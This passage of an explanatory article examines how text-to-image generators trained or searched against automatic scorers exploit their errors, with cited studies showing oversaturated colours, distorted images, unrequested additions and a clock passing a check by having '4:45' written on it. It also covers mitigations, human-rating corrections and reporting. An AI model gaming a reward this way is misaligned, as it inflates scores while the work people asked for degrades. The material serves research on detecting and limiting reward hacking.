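Soft-TIFA also isn't a direct estimate of how many images are correct. Gemini scored 44.6 on the geometric-mean version, but people found every detail correct in only 31.0% of its images. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the figures were 5.2 and 2.5%.

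### Why training exploits the scorer's errors

An image's score can be written as its true quality plus an error. Choosing the highest-scoring image therefore favours both high quality and errors that inflate the score. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, the highest-scoring of four images is then 0.73 standard deviations above average in quality, and its error is just as far above average. With a perfect scorer, the chosen image would be 1.03 standard deviations above average in quality. Selection still improves quality in this example, but half of the increase in score is error.

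Unlike ranking, training changes which images the generator makes. In a common method, the generator makes several images for a prompt, the scorer rates them, and training makes images like the above-average ones more likely and images like the others less likely. If the scorer gives higher scores to saturated colours, for example, each round can make the colours stronger. Eventually the images look unlike any that researchers used to compare the scorer with people, so its earlier agreement with people is little evidence of how well it rates the new images.

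Training often decides how strongly to reward each image by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which can make the problem worse. Scores of .801, .800, .800 and .799 then have the same effect as .90, .80, .80 and .70. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) argues that this turns meaningless differences into strong training signals. In its experiments, training a generator on HPSv2 kept raising the score, but image quality collapsed around step 160 and the colours became badly oversaturated. Training on UnifiedReward instead produced an unnaturally dark style.

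### When the reward rises but the images don't improve

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro using different scores as rewards and tracked how other scores changed. Training on the preference score HPS raised HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered scores that measure whether an image contains the right objects. Training on an object detector or an alignment model had roughly the opposite effect. VQAScore did not improve steadily under any of these rewards.

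GPT-4o then rated images from the trained generators. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, training on HPS, a preference score, raised the aesthetic rating from .55 to .65 but lowered realism from .55 to .47 and consistency with the prompt from .43 to .42. With the weaker 1-billion-parameter version, all three ratings improved.

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to find out why distorted images still scored well. In each pair, people had labelled one image as free of defects and the other as defective. HPS scored the defect-free image higher in only 53% of pairs, and ImageReward did so in about 68%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, since a distorted tennis racket can still be recognisable as a racket.

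Training on an alignment score alone can do even more damage. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained FLUX.2-dev on a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and Qwen3.6-27B answered them from the images. The training washed out detail and dropped styles and scenery that the prompts had asked for. The researchers also trained the generator on a preference score learned from about five million human votes, and on the two combined. The table shows how often two judges preferred the trained generator's image to the original's.

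| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference score alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, with a check for unrequested additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with vetoes for known exploits | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators' trained weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Ban and colleagues used Gemini to test five stages of each training run, then reported the best stage's results on the same 1,000 prompts. This favours the Gemini column most. They also trained each version with only one seed.

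People's votes support the final result. In blind comparisons on Arena's public leaderboard, the last version had an Elo rating of 1202, compared with 1133 for the original. That 69-point lead implies that the last version would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original, which is closer to GPT-5.4's figure than to Gemini's. The versions trained on a single reward weren't tested on the leaderboard, so the evidence that they failed comes only from the model judges.

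A score can also rise without people preferring the images when the generator stays fixed. Mun and colleagues' method, EPIC, makes or edits up to 32 images per prompt until one passes automatic checks. On 200 DrawBench prompts, this raised VQAScore from .856 to .896, but ImageReward fell from 1.21 to 1.04 and HPSv3 from 11.0 to 10.6. In blind comparisons with four other methods, including the generator's first attempt, people preferred EPIC's images 47% to 54% of the time for alignment and 47% to 52% for quality, and none of the differences was significant.

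EPIC did far better by GenEval 2's own scorer, Soft-TIFA, with its score rising from 34.2 to 71.5. That gain may be real, because GenEval 2's prompts contain more details to get wrong, but people didn't rate those images.

A search for images that pass a check can also find ones that pass in an unintended way. In *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025), the prompt asked for an analog clock at exactly 4:45, and the reward was a model's answer to whether the clock showed 4:45. The search produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face.

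Training a generator on written feedback can also teach it to add details that the prompt didn't request. In some methods, a vision-language critic rewrites the image description after finding a mistake, and the generator is trained towards the rewrite. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* tested this with a critic instructed to add warm sunset light to every scene. The share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images with sunset light rose from 2% to over 80%, with little or no improvement in alignment. Even a critic without this instruction added unrequested settings or lighting in 59% to 74% of its rewrites.

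### What limits the damage

The simplest precaution is to stop training early, but the reward can't show when to stop. In *ReDiF* (2025), which trains a fast generator to imitate a slower one, the reward kept rising or stayed at its maximum after the images had stopped improving. With further training, the images developed defects that the reward didn't penalize. *ReDiF* used a separate measure of image quality to decide how long to train.

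Another option is to penalize the generator for moving too far from its original version. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), long training led the generator to add people the prompt hadn't mentioned and shift images towards an animated style. These penalties, and limits on the size of each update, delayed the problems. Neither corrects the score, so the generator may still exploit it if training runs long enough.

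Adding a second reward works if it penalizes what the first one misses. Hong and colleagues used their labelled examples to improve the prompt that asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains defects. The resulting detector ranked the better image higher in 80% of the 202 pairs. Adding it as a reward alongside HPS when training the larger Janus-Pro raised realism from .47 to .66, while the aesthetic rating fell from .65 to .58.

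How the extra reward enters training also matters. Ban and colleagues found two common exploits among the failures, garbled text and photorealism where the prompt asked for another style, and built a detector for each. When the generator got extra reward for passing the detectors, its win rate was only 52.6% with Gemini as the judge. The win rate was 63.5% when the detectors acted as vetoes, cancelling any positive preference reward if they found an exploit. Under the veto, an image gets no reward just for avoiding an exploit, so the detectors don't become another score to maximize.

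Some remedies change the signal. *Pref-GRPO* compares the images in a group with each other instead of scoring each separately. This gives larger differences between rewards, and it avoided the collapse in the paper's tests. For the clock problem, *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* recommends wording the question to rule out the trick and splitting it into several simpler ones. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* has the critic write one description with the correct detail and a copy with the mistake. It then trains only on the difference between their effects, so added scenery largely cancels out. This kept sunset light to under 4% of images and raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's Soft-TIFA score by 11 points.

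The final generator should be tested with scorers that were not used in training. *ReCAST* (2026) found that training on GenEval lowered some separate measures of general visual quality, including HPSv3, even though ImageReward rose from 1.02 to 1.20. ImageReward alone would not have revealed this decline. Written criteria can also help. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) used them to show that an image optimized for HPSv3 had good surface quality but did not meet the prompt's requirements.

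### Correcting the score with human ratings

A small human sample can correct the average of a large automatic evaluation. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Score all N images automatically, have people rate a random sample of n, and calculate

estimate = average score of all N images + average of (human rating − score) in the sample

Suppose the scorer's average over 10,000 images is .80. On 400 randomly chosen images, human ratings on the same scale average .06 lower than the scores. The estimated average human rating for all 10,000 images is then .80 − .06, or .74.

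Its standard error is

√(s_f² / N + s_d² / n)

where s_f is the standard deviation of the scores and s_d is that of the differences between ratings and scores. If these are .20 and .25, the standard error is √(.04/10,000 + .0625/400), or about .0127. The 95% interval is .74 ± .025. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 ratings, so scoring another 90,000 images would hardly help.

The correction is unbiased even if the scorer is poor, as long as the sample is random, but a poor scorer doesn't save much work. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of .35, the 400 ratings alone would give a margin of .034, and reducing it to .025 would take about 760 ratings. In this example the scores correlate with the ratings at .71. If the correlation were zero, the correction would give a margin of about .04, which is wider than with the ratings alone.

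Multiplying the scores by a weight chosen from the sample avoids this, because the weight falls to zero if the scorer is useless. With the best weight and many automatic scores, a correlation of r between scores and ratings reduces the number of ratings needed by a fraction of about r². A correlation of .5 therefore cuts the number of ratings by only about a quarter, and a correlation of .7 cuts it by about half.

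Each generator needs its own correction. GenEval scored Bagel 3.4 points above Gemini, and applying the same correction to both would have kept Bagel ahead. In Kamath and colleagues' data, GenEval was 8.9 points too low for Bagel and 17.7 too low for Gemini, so separate corrections put Gemini 5.4 points ahead. Because the error depends on the generator, a correction measured before training doesn't apply to the trained generator.

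### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the scoring and judge how far to trust it:

- The scorer's exact version, the full question or instruction, how the score comes from the answer, and how many answers were unusable.
- The prompts, including whether a language model rewrote them before generation, and each generator's settings, seeds and number of images per prompt.
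- The average paired difference with its margin of error, and the share of prompts on which each generator scored higher.
- Agreement with people on recent images from the generators under test, with the human ceiling and the number of raters.
- Every use of the score, or a related one, to train a generator, pick images or choose when to stop training, and the results from an unrelated scorer.
- The size of the human sample, how the researchers chose it, and the corrected average for each generator.

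Suppose generator A averages .80 and generator B averages .77 on the same 1,000 prompts, with one image each. A's paired lead is .03 ± .015, and A scores higher on 54% of prompts. People then rate 400 random images from each generator, and the corrected averages are .74 for A and .73 for B. The corrected lead is .01 ± .04, using the standard deviations from the earlier example and treating the two estimates as independent. The report should say that A scores higher with this scorer, but that the ratings don't show which generator people would prefer.
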